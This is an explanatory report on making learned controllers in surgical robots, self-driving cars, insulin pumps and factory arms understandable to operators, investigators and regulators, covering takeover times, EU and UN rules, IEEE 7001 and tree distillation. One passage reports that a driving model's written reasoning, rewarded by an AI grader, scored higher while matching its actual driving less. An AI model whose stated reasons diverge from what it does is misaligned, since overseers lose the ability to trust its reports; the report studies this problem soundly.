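# Making learned controllers understandable while they operate in hospitals, roads, homes and factories

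## Learned controllers and the time available to check them

A learned controller is a trained model whose outputs move a physical machine. It may steer a car, work the jaws of a surgical instrument, set the dose of an insulin pump or bend the joints of a robot arm. Engineers train it on data or by trial and error, whereas an earlier generation would have written rules for its behaviour. Training lets the machine cope with scenes that are hard to describe in rules, but its behaviour then depends on millions or billions of numbers that no person can read like rules.

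People still have to rely on the machine while it runs. A surgeon supervises it, a driver may have to take back the wheel, and a technician has to find out why a machine dropped a part. A controller is understandable during operation when these people can predict what it will do, learn why it acts as it does, and see when it is failing, all soon enough to act on what they learn. How soon depends on how fast the machine acts and how fast the person can respond.

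### The control loop and the policy

Every controller repeats a loop. Sensors measure the surroundings and the state of the machine, the controller computes an action from the measurements, and motors, brakes or pumps carry it out. The action changes the world a little, and the sensors measure again. The policy is the rule that maps measurements to the next action. A thermostat's policy fits on one line, but a learned controller's policy is usually a neural network, a long calculation whose adjustable numbers (weights) are set during training.

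Some control loops are slow. An automated insulin system reads a glucose sensor, computes a dose and drives a pump every 5 to 10 minutes, according to *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery*. The established systems compute the dose with conventional control formulas, but a neural network can do the same job. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes a pilot trial in which six adults used a very small network for a week of ordinary life. In a later check, 99% of the network's small doses were within 0.0317 insulin units of what the original algorithm would have given.

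### Learning by imitation and by reinforcement

In imitation learning, people perform the task while sensors record the scene and their movements. Training then adjusts the network's weights until its output for a recorded scene resembles what the person did. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026), Yee, Oh and colleagues mounted sensors on the ordinary hand-held instruments a surgeon used to remove the appendix from live rabbits. They trained a policy for two robot arms on 849 of these recordings, totaling 135 minutes.

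A known weakness of imitation is that a small error can carry the machine into a situation that no demonstration covers. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a surgical robot to perform part of a gallbladder removal on pig organs outside the body. To address this weakness, the people who collected the data deliberately put the robot into failed states, such as a missed grasp, and then recorded how to recover (*SRT-H* project page, 2025).

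Resemblance to the demonstrations is also a poor guide to safe behaviour. Yee and colleagues ran each version of their policy 16 times in a simulator and counted the attempts in which an instrument moved more than 10 mm away from its entry point in the body wall. As they let training alter more of the network, the copying error on unseen recordings fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of attempts with a violation rose from 6% to 69%.

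Reinforcement learning trains a policy with a score instead of demonstrations. The policy tries actions, a formula rewards good outcomes, and training makes the rewarded actions more likely. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a study of blood glucose management, the policy sets an insulin dose every five minutes for a virtual patient, a mathematical model that returns the next glucose reading. Developers do most of this training in simulation because early trials go badly, but a policy that performs well in simulation may not perform well in a hospital ward. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a 2026 review, finds high success rates in simulation and identifies transfer to real conditions as a main limitation. Many developers now train a policy by imitation first, then refine it with reinforcement learning.

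### From a chain of stages to one network

For decades, engineers built robots and self-driving cars as a chain of stages. A perception stage turned camera images into a list of objects, a planning stage chose a path among them, and a control stage converted the path into steering and braking. A person could inspect what each stage passed to the next. If the car braked for no apparent reason, an engineer could check whether the perception stage had listed an obstacle that did not exist.

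An end-to-end model is one network, trained as a whole from sensor input to motion. It has no hand-designed interfaces, so training can improve every part for the sake of the final movement, and the engineer loses the places where she used to look. (Whether the exchange is worth it on the road is a matter of active dispute.)

To build a vision-language-action model, or VLA, developers take a model already trained on images and text and teach it to output motions. The Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a white paper from mid-2026, describes one popular method. Tokens are the word fragments that the model reads and writes, and developers redefine the least-used ones as movements. They then train the model on recordings of people operating a robot by remote control, paired with camera images and a written instruction such as "tidy the kitchen".

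Some VLAs also write text before they move. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) describes one such driving model as four sequential modules for preprocessing, reasoning, action generation and postprocessing. The reasoning module produces sentences about the scene, and the action module produces steering and acceleration. A trained network also generates the sentences, so their relation to the motion needs separate proof before they can serve as the inspection point that end-to-end training removed.

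### Four machines and how often they decide

A controller can make decisions less often than it moves, because one decision often covers several movements. Developers call this group of movements an action chunk.

Yee and colleagues ran their surgical policy on four live rabbits in a single day. It issued five actions a second. Each computation took a median of 23.5 milliseconds, and the software carried out three actions from each plan before computing a new one, about every 0.6 seconds. In the simulator, computing a new plan after every action raised violations from 19% to 69%. The policy completed three of the four operations. The surgeon supervised, told it by keypress which phase of the operation it was in, and could take back control at any moment. This is far ahead of ordinary practice, since most commercial surgical robots still have no autonomy, according to *Artificial Intelligence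 in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*.

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes a vision-language-action (VLA) model for driving. The model takes 99 milliseconds to turn camera images into a plan, just within the 100 milliseconds that developers typically allow, so it can make about ten plans a second. Each plan covers roughly the next six seconds of travel. Writing about 40 tokens of reasoning takes 70 of the 99 milliseconds, and a version that writes no reasoning needs only 29. NVIDIA has tested the model in a vehicle on city streets. Self-driving taxis from other developers already carry passengers in large cities.

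Home robots are at an earlier stage. The Physical AI Safety Institute counts at least two companies that promised to ship general-purpose humanoids to homes in 2026, and puts typical published success rates for such models at 80% to 90% in controlled tests. The nearest measured control rates come from a laboratory. *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) ran π0.5, a general-purpose VLA of the kind companies want in household machines, on a small bench-top arm. Each prediction contained ten actions, which should take a third of a second at the intended 30 actions a second. The arm did not keep that pace. It ran at 3.38 complete cycles a second in early diagnostics and 18.5 to 19.9 control steps a second in later bench measurements. At the later rate, ten actions last about half a second.

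Most factory robots are still single-purpose machines that repeat a programmed motion. The Danish robot-arm maker Universal Robots supports learned controllers, and in the company's *Physical AI*, its head of AI products says many AI models produce 10 to 30 outputs a second. The arm's own controller fills in the movement between those outputs, up to 500 times a second. His range is a round figure for models in general, and the page cites no test to support it. The rabbit policy is slower, at five actions a second. He also doubts that anyone can yet prove that a full end-to-end model will perform consistently over the long term.

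### Why a reliability of 99% is not enough

People need to understand these machines mainly because the machines make frequent mistakes. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) calculate in *What "Safe Robot" Means* that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes a day. A household can tolerate some of these, such as a dropped sock, but in a hospital a single mistake could kill someone.

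Errors also accumulate over a task. Kim and colleagues' robot had to complete 17 steps in a row. If each step succeeded 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence would succeed about 84% of the time. The robot succeeded on all eight gallbladders in the test. That is a good result but weak evidence of reliability, because a robot with a 30% failure rate would still succeed on all eight about 6% of the time.

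A model's score also depends on the conditions of the test. Researchers call it distribution shift when a model runs in conditions unlike those of its training. Yee and colleagues trained a separate network to recognise the phase of the operation from video. With the endoscope they used on the live animals, it agreed with the surgeon on only 24.6% of the steps.

No one can tell from an average which hundred movements will go wrong. Someone has to catch the failures that matter, and the rarer those are, the easier it is for a supervisor to stop looking.

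### How long people take

Researchers have timed human responses most thoroughly in conditionally automated cars. Such a car drives itself until it meets a situation outside its limits, then signals the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on the subject. It defines takeover time as the time from the signal to the driver's first conscious input, usually a clear turn of the wheel or press of the brake.

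Across 520 cases from the literature, mean takeover times averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Times were shorter in 1,143 cases from four car manufacturers, with means between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. Age, urgency, traffic and what the driver was doing beforehand all affect takeover time. The distributions have a long tail of slow drivers, so a design based on the average gives many people too little time.

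Noticing a hazard takes up part of the time available to check a learned controller. *Exploring the impact of display types of information about autonomous driving* measured how long people using different displays took to react to a developing hazard, such as a car drifting into their lane. Mean reaction times ranged from 0.44 to 2.07 seconds. Each group had only six people, so these figures give a rough range but can't be used to rank the displays.

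The first touch of the wheel does not end the process. *Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions* splits the driver's time into three parts: T₁ for the first reaction, T₂ for resuming control and T₃ for steadying the car. It compares their sum with the time available:

T_budget = (d_hazard − d_safe) / v

Here d_hazard is the distance to the hazard, d_safe is the gap that must remain, and v is the speed. A handover is feasible only if T_budget is at least T₁ + T₂ + T₃. If the hazard is 150 m ahead, the required gap is 30 m and the speed is 30 m/s, the driver has 4 seconds. The 2.72-second average roughly covers T₁ and T₂, which leaves only about 1.3 seconds to steady the car.

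None of these figures includes time to read an explanation. Alpamayo-R1 generates 40 tokens, or roughly 30 English words, in 70 milliseconds. A driver would need more than seven seconds to read them, assuming a reading speed of four words a second.

### Ninety metres

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres a second (108 km/h) and its planner makes ten plans a second. If the driver needs 3 seconds to read a short message and respond, the car travels 90 metres and the planner makes 30 newer plans before she acts. If the message explained a plan for the next six seconds, the car has already covered half the road in that plan. The explanation may be accurate, but it comes too late to affect the decision it explains.

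What the driver learned before the trip still helps. Psychologists use the term "mental model" for a person's working idea of how a machine behaves and why. A driver whose mental model includes "this car handles roadworks badly" is already watching when the first cone appears. The surgeon in the rabbit experiments did something similar but more formal, checking before each handover whether the instruments' starting position lay within the range of the demonstrations. All six measured quantities were within range for the first animal, and four of the six were for each of the second and third.

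A warning can also help without giving a reason, as long as it comes early enough. In road tests with two vehicles, *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* found that the takeover signal came on average 0.56 seconds before one car left its lane and 0.47 seconds before the other did, which is too late for almost any driver. The best amount of notice depends on what one wants from the driver. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites experiments in which drivers reacted fastest with 3 seconds of notice and most safely with 7, while another study found that they were most aware of their surroundings with 16 to 30. Liang and colleagues found that outcomes worsen again when the notice is needlessly long, and drivers may mistake a very early signal for a false alarm.

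Engineers can still use records that come too late to help the driver. Nobody in a moving car can follow ten reasoning texts a second, but an investigator can read them one by one the next day. Yee and colleagues established from their logs that the cutting jaw was closed in all 108 samples taken while the policy was applying electric current to tissue.

Where no person can respond in time, an automatic limit has to constrain the controller. Universal Robots runs a safety envelope of maximum speeds and virtual fences separately from whatever program moves the arm. Paul Golding of the chip maker Analog Devices told EE World that, as a rule of thumb, the shorter the time to decide and the larger the consequence, the more deterministic the technology must be. Guesswork is more acceptable in slow, contextual planning because there is time to recover from a mistake.

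Some machines run slowly enough for a person to follow. The planner in the gallbladder robot issued a plain-language instruction every 3 seconds, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, which is enough time for a surgeon to read "move the left gripper closer to me" and object. *Long-Short Term Agents for Pure-Vision Bronchoscopy Robotic Autonomy* (2026) describes a robot that steers a flexible scope through the airways, with each step held to a 3-second window. Its developers chose the delay to protect tissue, but it also gives a supervisor time to think. A patient with an insulin pump has minutes to follow what the pump is doing and object.

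### Three things that "understandable" can mean

People who ask for an understandable machine may want to predict what it will do, to know what caused an action, or to know that it is failing. A machine can meet one of these needs without meeting the others, and people in different roles, some with legal duties, have different needs.

Predicting a machine means knowing what it will do next in a given situation, which does not require knowing how it works. A passenger who has noticed that a car always slows early for junctions can predict that it will do so again without knowing why. Rachman and colleagues treat this ability to predict as the basic condition for using a robot at all.

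It can be hard to tell why a learned controller took one action rather than another, even when its behaviour looks sensible overall. *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning* follows one simulated adolescent through a day. The controller raised the insulin dose when glucose was high or climbing and stopped it when glucose was low, as it should. At other times the dose did not directly follow either the glucose readings or the meals.

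An explanation of an action is useful only if it is faithful, meaning that it names what actually caused the action. Changing the named cause should then change the action. Suppose a car slows down and its text output gives a cyclist as the reason. An engineer can erase the cyclist from the camera images and run the model again. If the car slows just as before, the explanation was unfaithful, even if it sounded sensible.

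NVIDIA's experiments show how easily a driving model's written reasoning can sound good without matching its driving. Before reinforcement learning, a small version of Alpamayo-R1 scored 0.62 for agreement between the two. In one case the model correctly wrote that the car should accelerate after a stop, but the car stayed where it was. The team then rewarded the model for reasoning that another AI model graded highly. The reasoning grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5, but agreement fell to 0.53. Agreement rose to 0.85 only when the team rewarded it as well. Even that score doesn't show that the reasoning is faithful, because text and motion can agree when both respond to the same scene and neither causes the other.

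A person or a simple check can detect that a machine is failing without identifying the cause. In the fourth rabbit, one robot arm started from an awkward joint position, and a simple check on the joint limits stopped it before the policy could act. The surgeon finished the operation by hand. The failure was even easier to see in an earlier test on a rabbit cadaver, where the network that recognised surgical phases typically jumped to the final phase within about ten seconds of the start. A surgeon who knows nothing about neural networks can see that this is wrong because she knows how long the operation takes.

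## Deciding who must understand the machine, what they must know and how soon

A testable requirement for understandability specifies who must understand the robot, what question they must answer, how long they have and what result counts as a pass. "The robot shall be understandable" specifies none of these, so nobody can test it. For a surgical robot, a testable requirement might read, "Within three seconds of an alarm, at least 19 of 20 trained scrub nurses can point to the arm that has stopped." A test team can check that with a mock-up and a stopwatch.

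A team should define what an explanation must do before choosing a method, because a team that starts from a method tends to deliver whatever explanation it produces. A heat map of the pixels that influenced a network may help an engineer, but it won't help a nurse decide whether to step back. The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) follows the same order. It defines explainability goals for each role, from users to auditors and regulators, and its guidance starts at a system's inception.

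### Six roles and their deadlines

*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft standard on transparency with five audiences: users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For a physical machine, it helps to split users into operators and patients or passengers, and to add the engineer who repairs the machine. Lawyers rely largely on the findings of investigators and certifiers, so the other six roles cover most cases.

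An operator, such as a supervising surgeon or a safety driver, mainly needs to predict what the machine will do and notice when it is failing, usually within seconds. If the deadline is under a second, an automatic limit has to handle the task instead.

A patient under anaesthetic cannot act on information, so in the few minutes before the operation when she can still ask questions, she needs to learn which steps the robot will perform and who can stop it. A passenger in a driverless taxi needs to know during the trip why the car has stopped and whether it is safe to get out. Bystanders have had no training, so they need to see at a glance whether the machine is about to move.

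A maintenance engineer has minutes or hours to find out which part failed. An investigator has months, but she depends on what the machine recorded in the seconds before the accident, so the recorder must capture what she will need. A regulator also has months, and needs evidence from many runs more than the reason for any single action.

The table specifies these roles for two machines. The surgical robot carries out one phase of an operation under a surgeon's supervision. The factory arm picks mixed parts from a bin beside a walkway. The deadlines are illustrative and don't come from any standard.

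| Role | Surgical robot | Factory arm |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic limit (no person can respond) | Is an instrument leaving its permitted region? 0.2 seconds | Has someone come within reach? 0.5 seconds |
| Operator | What is the next step, and does it suit this patient? 3 seconds | Why has it stopped, and is it safe to restart? 1 minute |
| Patient or passenger | Which steps will the robot do, and who can stop it? Minutes, before the operation | None |
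| Bystander | Is that arm about to move towards me? 1 to 2 seconds | Is it running, and how far does it reach? 1 to 2 seconds |
| Maintenance engineer | Is the fault in a sensor, a joint or the policy? 30 minutes, before the next patient | The same question, in 10 minutes, while the line stands still |
| Investigator | What caused the injury, and could it happen again? Months | The same question. Months |
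| Regulator | Does the evidence support the stated limits of use? Months, before sale | The same question. Months, before sale |

The machine's speed sets the shortest deadlines. A surgical policy that issues five actions a second leaves 0.2 seconds between actions, and an arm moving at one metre a second covers 50 cm in half a second. The surgeon's three seconds match the interval between instructions in Kim and colleagues' gallbladder robot. If the planner were faster, it would have to show her its steps further ahead or proceed without her approving each one.

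### The EU Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). It covers factory arms but not cars. In the consolidated text, EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), point 1.1.6(g) of Annex III sets an unusually direct duty to explain the actions of machines that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" and operate with varying levels of autonomy. Where relevant, manufacturers must design such a machine so that its operators receive an understandable account of "what it is going to do and why".

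The duty is weaker than this wording suggests. It appears in a list of ergonomic principles for reducing the operator's discomfort, fatigue and stress, so it was probably not drafted to prove the machine safe. It benefits only operators, sets no deadline and includes no test of whether the stated reason is the true one. Annex III also has a general clause for objectives that the state of the art cannot yet meet, which requires the manufacturer to come as close to them as possible. For a neural network, a manufacturer could plausibly invoke that clause for the requirement to explain "why", but hardly for the requirement to say "what".

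The regulation also leaves "self-evolving" undefined. On a narrow reading, the term covers only machines that go on learning after sale. This would exempt most policies in use today from the duty, because the manufacturer trains them once and then freezes them. On a wide reading, the term covers any behaviour that comes from machine learning. A builder who designs for the wide reading loses little if the narrow one prevails.

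Two neighbouring clauses limit how a manufacturer can meet the duty. The same ergonomic list includes "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", which weighs against any design that has an operator watch a nearly perfect arm for eight hours. Point 1.7.1.1 forbids overloading the operator with information, so a constant stream of reasons would probably break that rule.

The clause on starting gives bystanders some protection. If the operator cannot see that the danger zone is empty, and the control system cannot block a start while someone is inside, the machine must first give a sound or light signal, early enough for people to leave or prevent the start. The clause therefore sets a time limit but leaves the manufacturer to work out the number of seconds. Two further duties help maintenance engineers. The machine must be able to identify its safety-relevant software at any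 time, and automated machinery must have a connection for diagnostic equipment.

Point 1.2.1 contains the record-keeping duties. For self-evolving machines, the control system must allow the recording of data on how software-based safety systems make safety-related decisions, and this data must be kept for one year after collection. For all machinery, a log of interventions in the machine and of the safety software versions uploaded must be kept for five years after each upload.

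Both records serve only to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The clause gives an injured worker no right to see them. The one-year record covers the safety system, which may be separate from the learned controller. If a conventional speed limiter guards a learned picking policy, the clause requires data on the limiter's decisions but not on why the policy reached to the left. An investigator who needs data on the policy has to get that requirement into the specification herself.

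The regulation sets stricter requirements for control than for explanation. A self-evolving machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Most machines need an emergency stop as a backup to other safeguards. According to the European Parliament's summary, safety components with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning also need an independent assessment before sale.

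### The AI Act after the Omnibus

The EU's AI Act imposes heavy requirements on "high-risk" systems. A learned controller in a physical product is high-risk if it is the product itself or a safety component of it, and product law requires an independent assessment before sale. A surgical robot or an automated insulin pump would normally qualify.

Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These records must help people identify risks, follow the product after sale and monitor its operation. Under Articles 19 and 26, the provider (usually the manufacturer) and the deployer (the organisation using the system, such as a hospital) must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. If an investigation starts later than that, the logs may already have been deleted.

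The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's tested accuracy, the known circumstances that could affect that accuracy, the oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs. They must describe the system's capacity to provide information that helps explain its output only "where applicable". A provider can therefore sell a hospital a controller that doesn't explain its output, as long as the hospital can still interpret that output and use it appropriately.

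Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). They must also be able to override its output and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar (version on activeMind.legal). These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", with no time limits on the listed abilities. For a surgical robot, the safe state needs as much thought as the stop button, because an instrument that freezes halfway through closing a clip may do harm by staying where it is.

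Article 86 of the AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation. According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*, deployers must explain, on request, the role of AI in a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The right applies to uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, so it does not cover a surgical robot that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

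None of these high-risk duties applies yet, because the amending law postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026 (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then generally stay exempt until their design changes significantly. The Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where existing product law protects people well enough to limit some of the duties, so the final list of duties for surgical robots is still undecided.

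The Omnibus treats machinery differently, moving the Machinery Regulation from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B, which already contained the rules for cars. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that only a handful of the Act's provisions apply directly to products in Section B, and Articles 12, 13 and 14 are not among them. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP describes the aim as reorganising the obligations without eliminating them, and adds that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

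The instruction to the Commission covers the Act's technical requirements, its rule on providers' logs and its duties to monitor products and report incidents after sale. It does not mention Article 26, which requires deployers to assign competent, trained people to oversee the system. A hospital will have that duty for its surgical robot, but a factory owner, on the face of the text, will not have it for the arm.

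Classification may also depend on how the maker divides the machine into parts. Under the Omnibus, AI that only optimises performance or adds convenience is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The maker of the factory arm could argue that a failure of the learned policy endangers nobody, because a separate, conventional safety system stops the arm whatever the policy does. Accepting this argument would encourage a sound design, but it would also exempt the policy from the logging and transparency duties.

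### Cars, American medical devices and home robots

UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that keep their own lane on motorways while the driver does something else. Unusually, it sets a specific minimum time for the driver to respond. After asking the driver to take over, the car must wait at least ten seconds before it starts its own emergency stopping manoeuvre, except after a severe failure. That is ample for the average driver but not for the slowest. A recorder must log events such as activation, takeover requests and emergency manoeuvres with the date and time. The driver gets a clear request and a way to take control, but has no right to know why the car acted as it did.

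In 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Canadian and British regulators published guiding principles on transparency for machine-learning medical devices. The principles call for clear information on a device's intended use, development, performance and, where available, logic. They recommend fitting this information to the audience and to the stage of work at which it is needed, much as the table above does. The principles are not binding and set no minimum standard.

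The rules for home robots are the least settled. The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances that fall under the EU's low-voltage or radio equipment rules, and a humanoid with Wi-Fi is radio equipment. It is unclear from the text whether a humanoid that tidies the kitchen is a "household appliance". ISO 13482, a safety standard for personal care robots, first appeared in 2014, long before anyone sold a robot that runs on a vision-language-action model. ISO has since begun work on ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that have to balance actively.

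A two-legged robot falls over without power, which complicates even the stop button. Under the Machinery Regulation, a normal stop ends with cutting power to the motors. An emergency stop must not create additional risks, and it may trigger safeguard movements where necessary. For a humanoid, that could mean sitting down before the power goes off. The builder then has to show that the robot can still sit down when its learned controller has failed.

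### IEEE 7001 and what a test can establish

IEEE 7001-2021 is the final version of the standard that Winfield and colleagues describe. It is voluntary, and IEEE (2021) still lists it as active. It sets "measurable, testable levels of transparency" for each audience. The draft set the following levels of robot transparency for users and accident investigators.

| Level | User | Accident investigator |
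|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records and plays back the situation around the robot |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | The log follows an open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions |
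| 4 | A "what would you do if … ?" function | The log also includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

For the public, level 1 requires the robot to identify itself as a machine, and higher levels add information about the data it collects. Certifiers receive a description of the system and its validation at level 2 and a simulation at level 3. For lawyers, the requirements rise from certified quality management to complete audit trails. A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for a single audience. Winfield and colleagues call a claim of compliance misleading unless it states the level for each group.

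They also work through a specification for a fictional hospital cleaning robot, which requires levels 1 and 2 for users and level 3 for investigators. The specification must justify leaving out the higher levels, and for the investigators' log it does so on the grounds that the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. That justification does not apply to a surgical robot with a trained policy, so by the same reasoning its log should include the reasons for its actions. However, a neural network has no list of reasons to copy into a log. A vision-language-action model can write some, but they may not reflect what actually led to its actions.

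The level test might not catch this. An assessor checks whether the required property is demonstrably present, and a robot with a working "why" button has it. The draft defines transparency as honest information relevant to the causes of an action, so a strict assessor could reject invented reasons, but she would need her own test of faithfulness to detect them.

The Machinery Regulation comes closest of these texts to requiring an explanation from a moving machine, but it provides no test for one. Articles 12 to 14 of the AI Act and the FDA's principles call for information, and the AI Act also calls for logs and a stop control. The UN regulation sets a time in seconds, and IEEE 7001 sets a pass or fail for each level. A builder can combine them by taking the level from IEEE 7001 and adding her own deadline and a check that the reasons are faithful.

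Human oversight is also hard to test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that Article 14 of the EU AI Act expects overseers to stay aware of automation bias, their tendency to trust the system too much. An auditor can mark this requirement as met once the manual warns about the bias, but finding out whether surgeons catch the robot's mistakes requires planting mistakes in a simulator and counting how many the surgeons stop in time.

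## Choosing between a readable controller and a more capable one

A readable controller, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree, can be read directly to see how it decides, so it doesn't need the separate test of faithfulness that a stated reason does. But it may do its job less well. In recent comparisons, the loss in performance ranged from nothing to more than half the score, so a builder should measure it on her own task before she chooses.

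### The argument that readability is often free

Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She wants developers to stop relying on black boxes in bail, medicine and power grids, where a wrong prediction can do serious harm. A black box is a model that is too complicated to follow or that its owner keeps secret.

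In her view, after-the-fact explanations don't solve the problem. An explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it, so any explanation that is needed alongside the model must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in 10% of cases, and the reader usually can't tell which ones.

Rudin also calls it a myth that developers must give up accuracy to get a readable model, particularly when they have structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age and previous arrests. COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending, uses more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County in Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and previous offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. When Rudin worked on predicting electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms' performance differed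 by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped her team find mistakes in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly.

Rudin explains such results with the Rashomon set, the many models that fit a finite dataset almost equally well but differ in form and in some of their predictions. If this set is large and varied, it probably contains a model simple enough to read. She presents this as a theory that may or may not hold in a given field, so developers have a reason to look for a readable model but may not find one.

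Rudin's cases are all predictions. Control is harder in one respect, because a controller's mistake changes what it senses next, so one bad action can lead to a situation where the next action is worse. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) looked for the effect in policies and found some that visit the same states and take the same actions while relying on different inputs internally. This supports only part of Rudin's argument, because her set also includes models that disagree with one another, which gives a simple model more room to qualify, and because policies that behave identically may all be too long to read.

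### Why camera images are different

The main objection to readable controllers is that they are hard to understand when their input comes from a rich sensor such as a camera. One high-definition camera frame has about 2 million pixels with three colour values each, or about 6 million numbers. A decision tree can test whether one of those numbers exceeds a threshold, but "pixel 48,211 is brighter than 0.4" doesn't give people a useful reason for the controller's action. Thousands of pixels change when a cyclist moves a metre to the left, so a test on one pixel can't reliably show whether a cyclist is there.

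Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, that readability is harder to define there, and that relying on a short list of pixels makes no sense. She suggests a network that compares parts of a new image with stored parts of training images. To identify a sparrow, it matches the head, throat and feathers against known examples and adds up the similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from.

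Unlike identifying birds, which involves named parts and one right answer per photograph, folding towels or holding back tissue during surgery has no agreed list of parts for a robot to match. No short rule set is known to perform as well as a large network at these tasks.

The objection doesn't apply to every machine. An insulin controller works from glucose readings and past doses, and a balancing robot can work from a handful of angles and speeds. A developer can also use a network to turn images into a short list of named quantities, then use a readable decision tree to choose an action from that list. The network itself will still be unreadable, however. If it misses a cyclist, the tree will choose an action as if the road were empty, and its explanation won't reveal the mistake.

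### How to turn a network into a tree

A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no questions about the machine's measurements. The controller starts with the question at the top, and each answer leads either to another question or to an end point, called a leaf, that specifies an action. Questions and leaves are both called nodes.

Good decision trees are hard to train directly. The usual algorithms choose one question at a time without looking ahead, and in some cases they can do arbitrarily badly, according to *SPOT* (2025). Training a tree as a controller is harder still, because changing one question changes which situations the machine later meets. Researchers therefore often train a network first and then train a simpler model to copy it, a process called distillation.

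*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced the VIPER method, parts of which later studies still use.

1. Engineers train a network until it performs the task well. They also need Q(s, a), the total future reward if the machine takes action a in state s and the network makes every later decision.
2. They run the network, record the states it reaches and the action it takes in each, and fit a first tree to these pairs.
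3. They run the tree, which makes mistakes and reaches states that the network would have avoided.
4. For each of those states, they look up the action that the network would have taken and add the pair to the dataset.
5. They give each state a weight, w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a). Here V(s) is the future reward if the network chooses the action, and the second term is the future reward after the worst possible action.
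6. They draw a new training set in which states appear in proportion to their weights, fit a new tree, and return to step 3. After a set number of rounds, they keep the tree that performs best.

Running the tree addresses the weakness of imitation in states that no demonstration covers, while the weights help with the tree's limited size. Suppose a robot balancing a pole has an expected future reward of 100. While the pole is upright, even the worst push only reduces this to 98, so the weight is 2. When the pole is about to fall, the worst push ends the run and reduces the future reward to 0, so the weight is 100. The second state then appears 50 times as often in the training set, and the fitting algorithm uses more of the tree's questions to get it right.

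Bastani and colleagues prove that the tree's shortfall in reward equals the sum, over the states the tree visits, of the reward lost by taking its action instead of the network's. Counting how often the two disagree can therefore mislead. In a task they construct, one policy disagrees with the network in a single state and earns no reward, while another disagrees in almost every state and loses only a small fraction of the reward.

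Weighting disagreements made the trees much smaller. On the video game Pong, Bastani and colleagues needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while an earlier method that treats all disagreements alike needed 7,967. A tree with a single question could keep a pole balanced on a moving cart. The tree for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, needed 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189. The Pong tree received seven numbers that the researchers had extracted from the screen images, such as the ball's position and speed, rather than the images themselves.

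A tree's structure also makes it easier to check by computer. For a simplified Pong, VIPER produced a tree of 31 nodes that won every test game. A solver, a program that can check all possible starting positions at once, still found one from which the paddle missed the ball. The researchers added a question at the top of the tree to choose a safer action in that case, and the solver then proved that the tree never loses. Each check took under five seconds. The original network did not fail from that starting position, so the copying had introduced the fault. A distilled tree therefore needs its own safety tests, however well the original network performed.

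### How long a tree takes to read

Each extra level of tests can double the number of leaves, so a tree of depth 5 has up to 32 leaves and a tree of depth 10 up to 1,024. If a reader needs 5 seconds per leaf, she can read the smaller tree in under 3 minutes and the larger one in about 85 minutes. At the same pace, VIPER's Pong tree would take her 32 minutes and its HalfCheetah tree nearly 7 hours. Following a single decision is much quicker, because it takes at most 5 tests in the smaller tree and 10 in the larger.

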